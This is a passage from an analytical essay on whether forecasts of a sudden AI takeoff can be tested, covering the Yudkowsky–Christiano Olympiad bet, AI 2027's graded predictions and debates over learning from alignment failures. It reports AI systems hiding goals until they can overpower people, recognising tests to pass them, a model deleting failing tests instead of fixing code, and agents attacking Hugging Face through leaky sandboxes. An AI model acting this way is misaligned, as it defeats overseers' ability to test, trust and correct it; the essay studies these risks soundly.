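The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific claim. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would refute it. "Somewhere there is a swan that isn't white" is not falsifiable, even though finding such a swan would confirm it, because however many white swans we see, the next one might be black.

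Another ten years of steady progress wouldn't refute the claim that superintelligence could arrive abruptly, just as seeing more white swans wouldn't refute the claim that a non-white swan exists. A bolder version would be that AI will outperform the best humans at virtually every intellectual task within a year of taking over all the research at a leading company. That claim would be false if AI took over the research and a year passed without it reaching that level.

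Even the bolder claim can't be tested yet, because the trigger hasn't happened. Timing a takeoff would show whether it lasted a week, but would do little to help anyone prepare for it.

Many forecasts also come as probabilities, which a single outcome can't refute. If someone gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, they weren't necessarily wrong. But when two forecasters disagree, the one who gave the higher probability to what happened gains credibility over the other, in proportion to the ratio of their probabilities. This standard is weaker than Popper's, but it can use early evidence.

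### The charge that the theory fits everything

Barnett and colleagues direct the charge at Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of what a superintelligence would want. They argue that a theory about the effects of training ought to predict something about the systems companies have already trained, and they find no such prediction. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. By their account, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or expect AI this capable to be so easy to make friendly, then maintained that their theory had been compatible with these developments all along. Barnett and colleagues compare the theory to the suspicion that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody believes it without specific evidence.

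The charge of speculation also applies to claims about speed. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that computers were already fast enough to think and lacked only the right algorithm. AI then improved through ever larger training runs, and it was doing paid work long before it could match experts. An abrupt takeoff is still possible, but Yudkowsky's argument didn't lead anyone to expect the path AI has taken so far.

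S.K., who answered the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong, objects that no existing model could live independently of people or take over, so even a model with dangerous goals would gain nothing by trying. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that good behaviour refutes the theory, but it also makes the behaviour of today's models weak evidence either way.

If an event would raise confidence in a theory, its failure to happen must lower that confidence. Suppose someone gives a theory a 50% chance of being true, and some event is 80% likely if the theory is true and 40% likely if it is false. If the event happens, they should raise the theory's chance to 67%, and if it doesn't, they should lower it to 25%. So anyone who says that the last few years have made them more worried about a sudden takeoff should be able to say what could have happened in those years to make them less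 worried.

Yudkowsky answers that endpoints are often easier to predict than the paths to them. A spectator can't guess the next move of the chess program Stockfish but can be sure that it will beat a human. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. These examples are sound, though a well-tested theory or a long record supports each prediction. A climate forecast for 2100 also comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, which people can check sooner.

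More importantly, Yudkowsky can't use this answer to defend the claim that superintelligence will arrive suddenly. That claim is about the path to superintelligence, which he concedes is harder to predict than whether superintelligence will exist some day.

Both sceptics and believers can misuse falsifiability. Suppose one hypothesis is that people can't build superintelligence by 2100, and its rival is that they can. A sceptic may treat superintelligence like the black swan and say that until somebody produces one, we should assume that nobody can. A believer could argue the same way. If superintelligence is out of reach, the believer says, there must be some obstacle, such as a proof that only blind search through an astronomical number of designs would find one, and until somebody produces the obstacle, we should assume that there isn't one. Both turn an open question into a default that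 favours their own side. Popper's criterion shows whether a claim can be tested, but it gives no reason to prefer one untested claim to another.

### Whether gradualism forbids anything

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to develop incrementally, as most technologies do, and they think this would leave time to correct mistakes unless AI went instantly from weak to overwhelmingly powerful. If their view rules out only an instant change, even a two-month takeoff would be compatible with it, and it is hardly easier to refute than the view they criticize.

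Christiano's version rules out more, because he claims that a slightly worse system always comes first and matters almost as much. It would be wrong if AI went straight from economic insignificance to superintelligence. In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he gave a 25% chance that, before 2045, automation would produce four years in a row of real economic growth above 10%. Yudkowsky would win if it became clear that no time remained for four such years, for example because economic growth jumped from below 10% one year to 50% the next.

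This is a real test, but as Christiano recognized, Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. With a 25% forecast, Christiano could also lose without having been badly wrong.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that both sides can explain away evidence against their views. It drew on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that levels off well before it. Models at the time were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign that the models had limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software tools and predict that the models would soon improve.

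Sceptics could explain away good results in the same way. As AI took over more research tasks, those who expected fast progress thought it would help automate the rest. Sceptics could reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so rapid progress on them would only bring AI to the next obstacle sooner. None of these explanations is unreasonable, which makes the claims hard to test.

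### The wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a nearer event on which they disagreed, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8%. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked credibility, measured in bits:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
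- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

One bit means that an observer who had trusted both men equally should now give Yudkowsky's views twice as much weight as Christiano's. The smaller amount would have meant giving Christiano's views about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky's.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the page of a prediction market on the question, records the terms on which Christiano had said he would concede. The developers had to build the AI before the contest and couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems. The AI had four and a half hours for each day's problems, and the developers couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. The two men had never quite agreed on the deadline,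 since Yudkowsky had written of the capability existing "by end of 2025" and Christiano of an AI built before the contest. The July results came early enough for either, so Yudkowsky seems to have won his bit.

It is hard to say what Yudkowsky's win in the bet is evidence for. Christiano at first thought that an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was totally out of reach by 2025. He raised his estimate within the week after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, though he had seen no new progress in AI. His 8% was therefore largely a judgement about how hard the problems are. He later added that, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question, observers could reasonably leave their views mostly unchanged.

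Luck also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With a different mix of problems, the same systems might have missed gold or done better. Christiano had been more confident in his forecast about the hardest problem than in his forecast about the medal. He gave AI only a 4% chance of solving that problem, and in 2025 neither system solved it.

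The larger difficulty is that the wager was about how soon AI would reach a certain level in mathematics, while the dispute was about whether progress would be smooth. A gold medal one year after a silver is fast progress, but not a sudden jump. The two men had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk something too. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Their views apparently imply much the same about the years before a takeoff, so events in those years can't do much to show which view is right. Christiano wrote during the exchange that he didn't "think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined."

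### The forecasts in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to prove wrong because it makes dozens of dated predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over coding early in 2027 and leads to superintelligence by the end of that year.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first nine months of the scenario with what happened, and puts progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than predicted, but its revenue of about $20 billion a year was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of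 the qualitative predictions were on schedule, although the leading companies were closer together than the scenario predicted.

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged and which time-horizon curve is used. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, because nearly half of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as forecast. Time horizons grew at 66% of the predicted pace according to the originally published curve, which contained an error, and at 104% according to a corrected one. The forecasters also graded their own predictions. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside check, gives a broadly similar picture. In April 2026 it listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as still emerging or not yet testable.

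*AI 2027* made two forecasts for the end of 2026 that bear directly on a takeoff. One was that AI would make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast. METR's findings at Anthropic imply a figure of about 1.8, or 1.4 on Tadepalli's view of the causes. That is close to the forecast, but Anthropic is the company with the clearest acceleration, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up.

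The other forecast has fared worse. The model behind the scenario implied that AI would have an 80% success rate on coding tasks that take about three working weeks, or 120 hours. In November 2026 the best public AI models reached only 27 hours, at a 50% success rate. Going from 27 hours to 120 would take more than two doublings, or almost eight months at the pace METR measured, and reaching 80% reliability would take longer still. The comparison is rough, because METR's newest tasks are harder than its old ones and companies may have better models that they haven't released.

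The scenario is falsifiable, and some of its predictions have come too early. When that happens, its forecasters move the dates. In the scenario, the takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, the forecasters estimate mid-2028 to mid-2030. This is a sensible way to forecast, and they have revised in both directions. Their expected dates moved later during 2025, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

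None of this has yet tested the takeoff. The predictions graded so far are about progress led by humans, and they could all be right even if AI then failed to accelerate its own development. The most useful forecasts are therefore about what comes after automation. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median was about one year from full automation of coding to superintelligence, and Lifland's was about two. Those forecasts specify a starting point and an outcome, though as medians they allow for slower outcomes. AI Futures Project also warned that by the end of 2026 it would probably still be hard to say with high confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

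### Curves that agree and then part

More data might not settle the question either. Ord shows that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one assumes a particular form for the growth curve.

Suppose that the speed of improvement depends in some way on the current level of capability, so that dA/dt = f(A). The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed. Adding up these times from today's level A₀ gives the total time to reach infinity:

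t\* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth has a vertical asymptote if the total time needed to pass through every level of capability is finite. Any range that researchers have already measured adds a finite amount of time, whether progress was fast or slow, so whether the total is finite depends entirely on levels that nobody has reached. Whether current returns look too low for an asymptote or high enough to produce one, they could change at those levels.

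In an invented example, two processes start with a capability of 1 and grow identically for three years, with the second doubling taking half as long as the first. After that, process A's growth rate keeps rising in proportion to its capability, while process B's stays where it was at year 3, perhaps because the time needed to build each new model can't get any shorter.

| Time | Process A | Process B |
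|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 3 months | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 | 6.6 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 8.5 |
| 4 years | infinite | 10.9 |

At year 3, even perfectly precise measurements of past growth could not distinguish the two processes. Three months later they differ by less than 4%, a gap that the noise in most AI benchmarks would hide, and process A is then only nine months from its asymptote.

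The boundary can be finer than that. Capability A never becomes infinite in finite time if its growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, but it does if the rate is proportional to that logarithm raised to the power 1.01. The two growth rates differ by less than 3% for capabilities between 3 and one million.

Some claims can still be tested. If someone assumes that growth follows a power of capability, as in the growth equation, the measured exponent implies a future course, and the argument is then about the assumption. Growth also doesn't need a vertical asymptote to be worrying. Ord considers a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. It would never reach infinity in finite time, but it would grow about 310-fold in the first year. For most purposes, the useful claims are about finite gains in finite periods, which people can check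 once the period is over.

Ord accepts that measured returns above the threshold are some evidence for an explosion, and that returns below it are some evidence against. Researchers can also look at how the returns are changing, and at how fast and how far the generation time can fall. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the initial training of models and for later reinforcement learning. That seems a good idea, because it is much easier to agree on how long a training cycle takes than on how intelligent the resulting model is.

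The choice of measure can also produce a false alarm. Suppose an AI gets 90% of some set of tasks right, then 99%, then 99.9%. On average it fails once in 10 tasks, then once in 100, then once in 1,000. If accuracy then rises to 100%, the average number of tasks per failure becomes infinite, though accuracy has improved by only 0.1 percentage points. METR's time horizon is partly a measure of this kind. It could rise sharply because models became fully reliable at the sort of task METR uses, even if they still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

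### Which indicators could decide

The workshop at Georgetown compared four models of how automation might go. In an explosion, AI does a growing share of research and each gain speeds up the next. In a fizzle, AI's share also grows, but the gains are too small to sustain the acceleration. In a third model, some kinds of work are hard to automate and slow down the rest. In the "expanding pie" model, people keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they remain central even if progress is very fast.

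A rise in the share of code written by AI is compatible with all four, so it doesn't help much to distinguish them. Telling an explosion from a fizzle requires checking whether the pace of progress keeps rising as AI's share does. To recognise an expanding pie, Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether human researchers keep taking on new types of task that are hard to automate. Companies could collect this data fairly easily, although few outsiders would see it.

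Toner and colleagues also divide research work into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of a research programme. When they wrote, they knew of tests for the lower two levels but none for the upper two. Realistic tests of the upper levels would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments, which are either secret or public enough to have leaked into the training data. AI can't do all of AI research until it can do the top-level work, so clear evidence from that level might appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they propose measuring how long AI takes to move from each level to the next.

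Changes inside companies show how AI is actually being used, but they tend to appear late. For example, a company that lays off junior engineers while hiring scientists may expect to automate engineering, but AI could sideline human researchers before the hiring figures change. Better early signs would be whether AI can handle messy tasks, with vague instructions and no clear measure of success, and whether it can learn new skills while it works. Both are hard to measure, so this evidence is often unavailable.

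Outsiders also have limited access to the evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic supplied much of what the workshop's participants had asked for, but it was heavily redacted. If companies keep their best research models to themselves, outsiders might see few effects until a takeoff was well under way. The participants disagreed about how likely this was, but broadly agreed that it was possible.

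### What the two sides disagree about

If people disagreed about present facts, better measurement might reduce their disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. They used three language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk (human extinction or something comparably bad), 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

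The models then compared the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones, pair by pair, and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. A disagreement counted as a root if it didn't depend on any other.

| Type of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
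| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The rest, about 4%, were about definitions. People talked about present facts the most, but these caused only half as much disagreement as their share of the discussion would suggest. In one of the pairs, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of their other disagreements follow from that one.

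The percentages are less exact than they look. The guests of one podcast aren't a sample of experts, and the topic was existential risk, which covers much more than an abrupt arrival. Language models did the summarising, extracting and sorting, and had to infer premises that speakers left unstated. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which supports the quality of the extraction but not the models' classification of the disagreements.

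Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also found that their disagreement was about causes and forecasts rather than values. They expect such disagreements to narrow as evidence accumulates. That is probably right for forecasts about next year. But the experts' views converged little during the earlier project, and a forecast about a takeoff may stay unresolved until the takeoff happens.

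Interviews are another way to find out what would change people's minds. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

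In 22 of the interviews, the researchers discussed milestones or evidence that would considerably change their view. Eight mentioned coding ability, and one wanted to see 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Five mentioned demonstrations such as success in mathematics contests or the discovery of a new algorithm. Three mentioned gains in researchers' productivity, and one of them suggested watching for a tenfold gain. One participant thought a time horizon of 40 hours was perhaps five doublings away.

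Many of these milestones have since been reached or nearly reached. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and the best public time horizon is within one doubling of 40 hours. But most of the milestones show that AI can do research, which few people doubt by late 2026. They don't show whether research done by AI would then accelerate, which is where the participants' predictions differed. Tests have the same problem that one participant saw in regulatory limits: the more concrete they are, the less they have to do with the intelligence explosion that people are worried about.

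The interviews also suggest that people's views depend on more than evidence. Academics told Field and colleagues that talk of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher taken for a crackpot. People at the companies said that their leaders encouraged such talk, while sceptics noted that companies which depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 people they invited, so the numbers are weak evidence about researchers in general. The pressures described in the interviews are still plausible, and are a reason not to count either group's confidence as evidence.

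### Observations that would count

Claims about unintended arrival are easier to test than claims about speed, because companies train new models several times a year. Before each large training run, a company could write down what it expects the model to be able to do and let outsiders compare this with the result. A long record of accurate forecasts would make an unforeseen arrival seem less likely, while repeated large surprises would make it seem more likely. For speed, the most anyone can do is state in advance which observations would count against each view and how its supporters might try to explain them away.

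| Observation | View it would count against | What supporters of that view could still say |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all the research at several companies for two years, and progress gets no faster | AI research by AI leads to an explosion | Chips were scarce, and more of them will set it off |
| The pace of progress doubles every year for several years, while computing power for research grows no faster than before | Diminishing returns soon stop the acceleration | The gains are confined to work that is easy to check |
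| Human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do | AI will soon do all of AI research | The next model will do that work too |
| Each new model still takes months to build, although AI does the building | Many rounds of self-improvement fit into days or weeks | A single round could bring a large jump |
| A system is years ahead of the trend on most measures, and no useful weaker version came first | A slightly worse version always comes first and matters almost as much | Progress was smooth on some other measure |
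| Automation makes the economy grow by over 10% a year for four years running, before superintelligence | AI changes little until a sudden takeoff | The sudden part is still to come |
| Companies' written forecasts of their next models prove accurate year after year | Superintelligence could arrive unforeseen | None of those models was a jump |
| Testers find that a model in use for months is far more capable in general than its developer knew | A developer would soon notice a superintelligence | A gap that large would be easier to see |

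## Whether there would be time to learn from mistakes

Several of the observations that could settle the dispute would come only during a takeoff. That would matter less if people could correct their mistakes. Aircraft became safe partly because engineers investigated crashes and changed the next design, and there were always people left to do this after a crash. The speed of a takeoff matters mainly because it limits how many times people can correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even in a slow takeoff, people could not correct the most important mistake.

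### One attempt

Their argument is about alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. They divide AI development into *before*, when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and *after*, when it would succeed if it tried. The argument has five steps:

1. An AI too weak to overpower people has no real opportunity to do so, but a strong enough AI does.
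2. Developers can safely test their methods only on AI that is too weak.
3. The methods must then work on the first AI that is strong enough, because nobody would be left to correct a failure.
4. Methods for controlling something complicated often fail the first time people use them in conditions they could not test.
5. So the methods will probably fail when it matters.

The book's online supplement, quoted in the discussion under the computer scientist Boaz Barak's *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of someone who wants to make a co-worker named Bob dictator of a country and could first make him mock dictator of a town. Bob's good behaviour in the town would show little, because the townspeople could still beat him up and he would have no army to send against parliament. Kraus relates that the book also compares alignment to building space probes, whose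 faults often appear only after launch. Engineers sometimes get a probe right the first time, but the supplement says they rely on strong predictive theories, which AI researchers lack.

Steps 1 to 3 are true almost by definition if some AI will eventually be strong enough. Step 4 is the weak point. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from MIRI, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, although its makers never tested it there. Whether a method still works depends on which conditions change. Another participant compared cars with satellites. A crash test is good evidence about a new car because the cars on the road are nearly exact copies of the one that crashed. Satellite engineers can test parts in a vacuum chamber, but they can't remove the effects of gravity.

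Yudkowsky replied by supposing, as a rough count, that two dozen things change between *before* and *after*. Developers see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, but the remaining six surprise them. He doubts that even two-thirds of their solutions to the problems they expected would work on the first attempt.

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between an imaginary optimist and pessimist, uses Yudkowsky's warning about long chains of probabilities against him. If developers have a 95% chance of handling each of 24 independent changes, their chance of handling them all is 29%. For a 90% chance overall, they would need 99.6% on each. The optimist suspects that this calculation makes success look harder than it is. Someone could have argued in the same way that no program would ever make pictures people like, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours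 and composition right all at once.

The optimist is right that the problems may not be independent, since one good training method could solve many of them. But the example of image generators also supports the pessimist. Early ones often drew hands with too many fingers, and their developers fixed this in later versions. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody could make that kind of correction after a takeover.

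Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical attempt, but *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes him rejecting the further claim that developers can't learn anything useful from earlier failures. Developers would still have only one critical attempt, but what they learned beforehand could make it likely to succeed. If earlier failures taught them enough to raise their chance of handling each of the 24 changes from 95% to 99%, their chance of handling all of them would rise from 29% to 79%.

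### Systems in between

Barnett and colleagues doubt that a sharp line separates *before* from *after*. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which couldn't take over the world either. They argue that AI will pass through the same middle range, and that people will see what goes wrong there and correct it. They make the same point about genetically engineering people to be more intelligent. After many generations, the enhanced people might be able to defeat everyone else, but by then the rest of humanity would have had long experience with moderately enhanced people.

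Barnett and colleagues also think the method has already worked for AI. OpenAI's language models became much better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5, even though nobody had discovered a general solution to alignment. OpenAI released the models, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions.

Kraus likewise finds no clear reason in the book to expect a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too powerful to stop. But both of Barnett and colleagues' comparisons involve slow change. Human generations take decades, and controlling a company like Microsoft can take years. The American government sued Microsoft under competition law in May 1998, and a judge approved most of a settlement in November 2002. Microsoft was still much the same company by then. At the pace METR measured in 2026, AI time horizons would grow about 30,000-fold in those four and a half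 years.

The improvement in language models is real evidence that developers can learn from failures, but mostly from failures they could see. Other failures can stay hidden, as they did when Google mistakenly penalised a model's written reasoning.

### Countermeasures and slow adoption

LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, expects AI to progress gradually and defences to keep up. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI advances step by step in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and dominate humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

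LeCun gave a more detailed version in the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed. He expected that an AI trying to manipulate someone would have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would work like a spam filter. He also expected breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He argued that every technological breakthrough in history has led people to develop countermeasures. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but not from extinction.

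That reply is fair, because people developed past countermeasures after attacks that left them able to respond. LeCun's spam filter also works only if the defender has an AI as good as the attacker's. Hugging Face could not have defended itself with the model that mainly drove the attack, because that model was an unreleased OpenAI prototype.

Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents of 2026. He calls them "totally preventable" and blames leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test agents. He may well be right about the cause. OpenAI could then learn from the mistake and repair its sandboxes, but only because the attack did limited damage.

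Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow adoption to leave time to learn from mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. That spread is usually slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. In medicine and other areas where errors can kill, caution and regulation slow adoption further. People would therefore see how AI behaves in less important jobs before trusting it with more important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

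This describes hospitals and banks well, but not the companies that build AI, which have adopted it fastest and where an intelligence explosion would begin. An AI can also do harm before anyone adopts it, as OpenAI's prototype did. Resilience is a sensible aim for most of the harms AI might cause, and much of it would be worth having however fast takeoff is, but it can't help after a failure that leaves nobody to recover.

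### What a passed test shows

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, Howe and colleagues (2025) argue that tests reveal little about how an AI would use real power. Watching a politician play a board game wouldn't show whether they abuse power. An AI that wanted power could behave well until it had a chance to seize it, a strategy that even fairly unintelligent people manage.

The more often an AI recognises tests, the weaker a pass is as evidence that it is safe. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model always passes. A dangerous one fails nine times in ten if it doesn't recognise the test, and always passes if it does. If it never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to 9%. If it recognises nine tests in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to 48%. A failure would still show that the model is dangerous, so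 only passes lose their value. Test recognition is already a practical problem with models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Barak thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's example leaves out all the intermediate Bobs. These are AI systems that will do the work of interns, then junior and senior employees, and later perhaps a real mayor, with real consequences at each stage. Barak considers it very unlikely that the catastrophe would come without warning, because every one of these systems would have to hide its intentions perfectly when none can do its other tasks perfectly. If people fail, Barak expects it to be because they "had many shots and missed them all".

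An objector in the same discussion replied that an AI clever enough to take over would not reveal itself through small rebellions first. Barak answered that a tendency to act covertly should change gradually from one generation of models to the next, and that people would see it in the weaker models. The evidence of 2026 supports Barak so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left reasoning that investigators could read, and they did not wait until they were sure they would succeed.

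Seeing a failure does not guarantee that anyone will learn from it. Yudkowsky complains that one of Anthropic's models was deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code, and that nobody paused development to find a cure. A comment under the dialogue about the multiple-stage fallacy argues that a team that noticed problems A, B and C only when they occurred, and then fixed them, is less likely to prevent problem D than a team that had predicted all three. By that standard, the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI made many of its fixes after release. Developers could keep a public list of the problems they had predicted and the ones that surprised them, which would show whether they were getting better at predicting problems.

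### A rise over three years

Suppose AI takes three years to get from human level to being able to overpower people, and its capability doubles every 3.6 months, so that it grows about a thousandfold over that time. Suppose also that developers need one month to fix a problem once they see it, and governments need two years to bring a rule into force.

| When people first see the problem | Capability then, compared with the end | Developers' fix is ready | Government's rule is ready |
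|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1% | after 1 month | after 2 years |
| After 1 year | 1% | after 13 months | after 3 years, just in time |
| After 2 years | 10% | after 25 months | after 4 years, a year too late |

Developers could go through 36 rounds of finding and fixing problems, which is roughly what Barnett and colleagues have in mind, but governments would get only one. Even if governments began drafting a rule on the first day, it would take effect after two years, and a replacement for a bad rule would arrive a year too late. For a rule to take effect in time, governments would have to act on problems visible in systems with at most 1% of the final capability. If growth accelerated, with a growth exponent of 1.2 and the same thousandfold rise over three years, that figure would be 0.4%.

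So a three-year rise gives companies many chances to learn but governments hardly any. Some problems need governments, because a company can repair its own sandbox but can't make a competitor do the same. Bensinger and colleagues point out that if a cautious developer stops after finding a danger, that doesn't prevent a less cautious one from carrying on.

The example also shows why gradual progress does little to reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. All 36 rounds happen before the AI can overpower people, and the resulting fixes then have to work in month 37, when it can. Capability grows by only about 21% in a month, so Barnett and colleagues would expect little to change. Shlegeris thinks that if developers had improved their methods against one kind of cheating and seen them work up to AI that could replace AI researchers, those methods would probably also work for the next tenfold increase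 in effective computing power.

But a small rise in capability can make a large difference to what an AI can do. A participant in the discussion of *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster. The temperature fell gradually, but the seals either held back the hot gas or did not. If an AI has been behaving well only because it could not win, that reason first disappears in month 37, whereas nothing special happens that month if training gave it decent goals. More time helps only if developers use it to find out which of the two they have built.

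People who accept most of the same facts disagree about how much a few years would help. In the discussion of *The Problem*, one participant estimated that a three-year period with AI near human level would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Yudkowsky thought Anthropic would fail even with two extra years for testing. Neither view is based on measurement, but the first seems more reasonable than assuming three years wouldn't help, because researchers can at least look for hidden goals in systems that are still too weak to act on them.

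### What would change if takeoff were slow

A slow takeoff would let people use each AI to help make the next one safer. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether humans alone could align a strong superintelligence. Humans would first align an AI slightly below human level, then work with it to align the next one, and so on. If this whole process took a week, people would have little chance to check the work.

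Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan because they think an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and because people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Neither objection depends on speed. If both are correct, a slow takeoff would produce many proposals and no way to choose among them. Kraus finds it hard to rule out AI that is clever enough to help and still safe enough to use. That seems right, since an assistant can contribute experiments and criticism without solving the whole problem.

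How much warning the public gets also depends on the speed of takeoff. Over several years, people would probably see job losses, fraud and more incidents like those of 2026, and Kraus notes that alarm about them could lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity is bad at responding to shocks. This is again a claim about people, not the speed of takeoff, and it could prove true over ten years as easily as over one.

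Even in a slow takeoff, there would be a first time that an AI could overpower people, and it might have hidden its goals until then. Developers also might not know when that time had come. The comparison with space probes understates this difficulty, because everyone involved with a probe knows its launch date. Unintended arrival would make the one-attempt problem worse even if progress were slow, because developers might begin their only attempt without knowing it and leave out precautions they would otherwise have taken.

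## Who has to prove what

People who disagree about a sudden takeoff often say that the burden of proof lies with the other side. They can mean the burden in inquiry, which is the duty to support a belief before asking others to share it, or the burden in policy, which is the duty to produce evidence to change the default that applies while a question is still open. The two are separate in drug regulation. In most countries a company can't sell a new drug until it has shown regulators that the drug is safe and works, but nobody has to believe in the meantime that the drug is harmful. For most other products the default is the reverse, so a company can sell a new kind of chair until somebody shows that it is unsafe.

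Someone can therefore think that nobody has made a good case for an intelligence explosion and still want developers to show that their next system is safe. The critic in Persuasion who calls runaway self-improvement a fallacy also wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. Someone can also take an explosion seriously and see little point in precautions. Noah Smith, on Noahpinion, thinks that if an explosion is possible it will happen, and that slowing AI down would delay it by only a few years.

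### Extraordinary claims

Reason's reviewer judges Yudkowsky and Soares's book by the maxim that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. The claim is that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence, which will inevitably kill everyone. The reviewer finds that the book offers thought experiments and unexamined premises instead of evidence.

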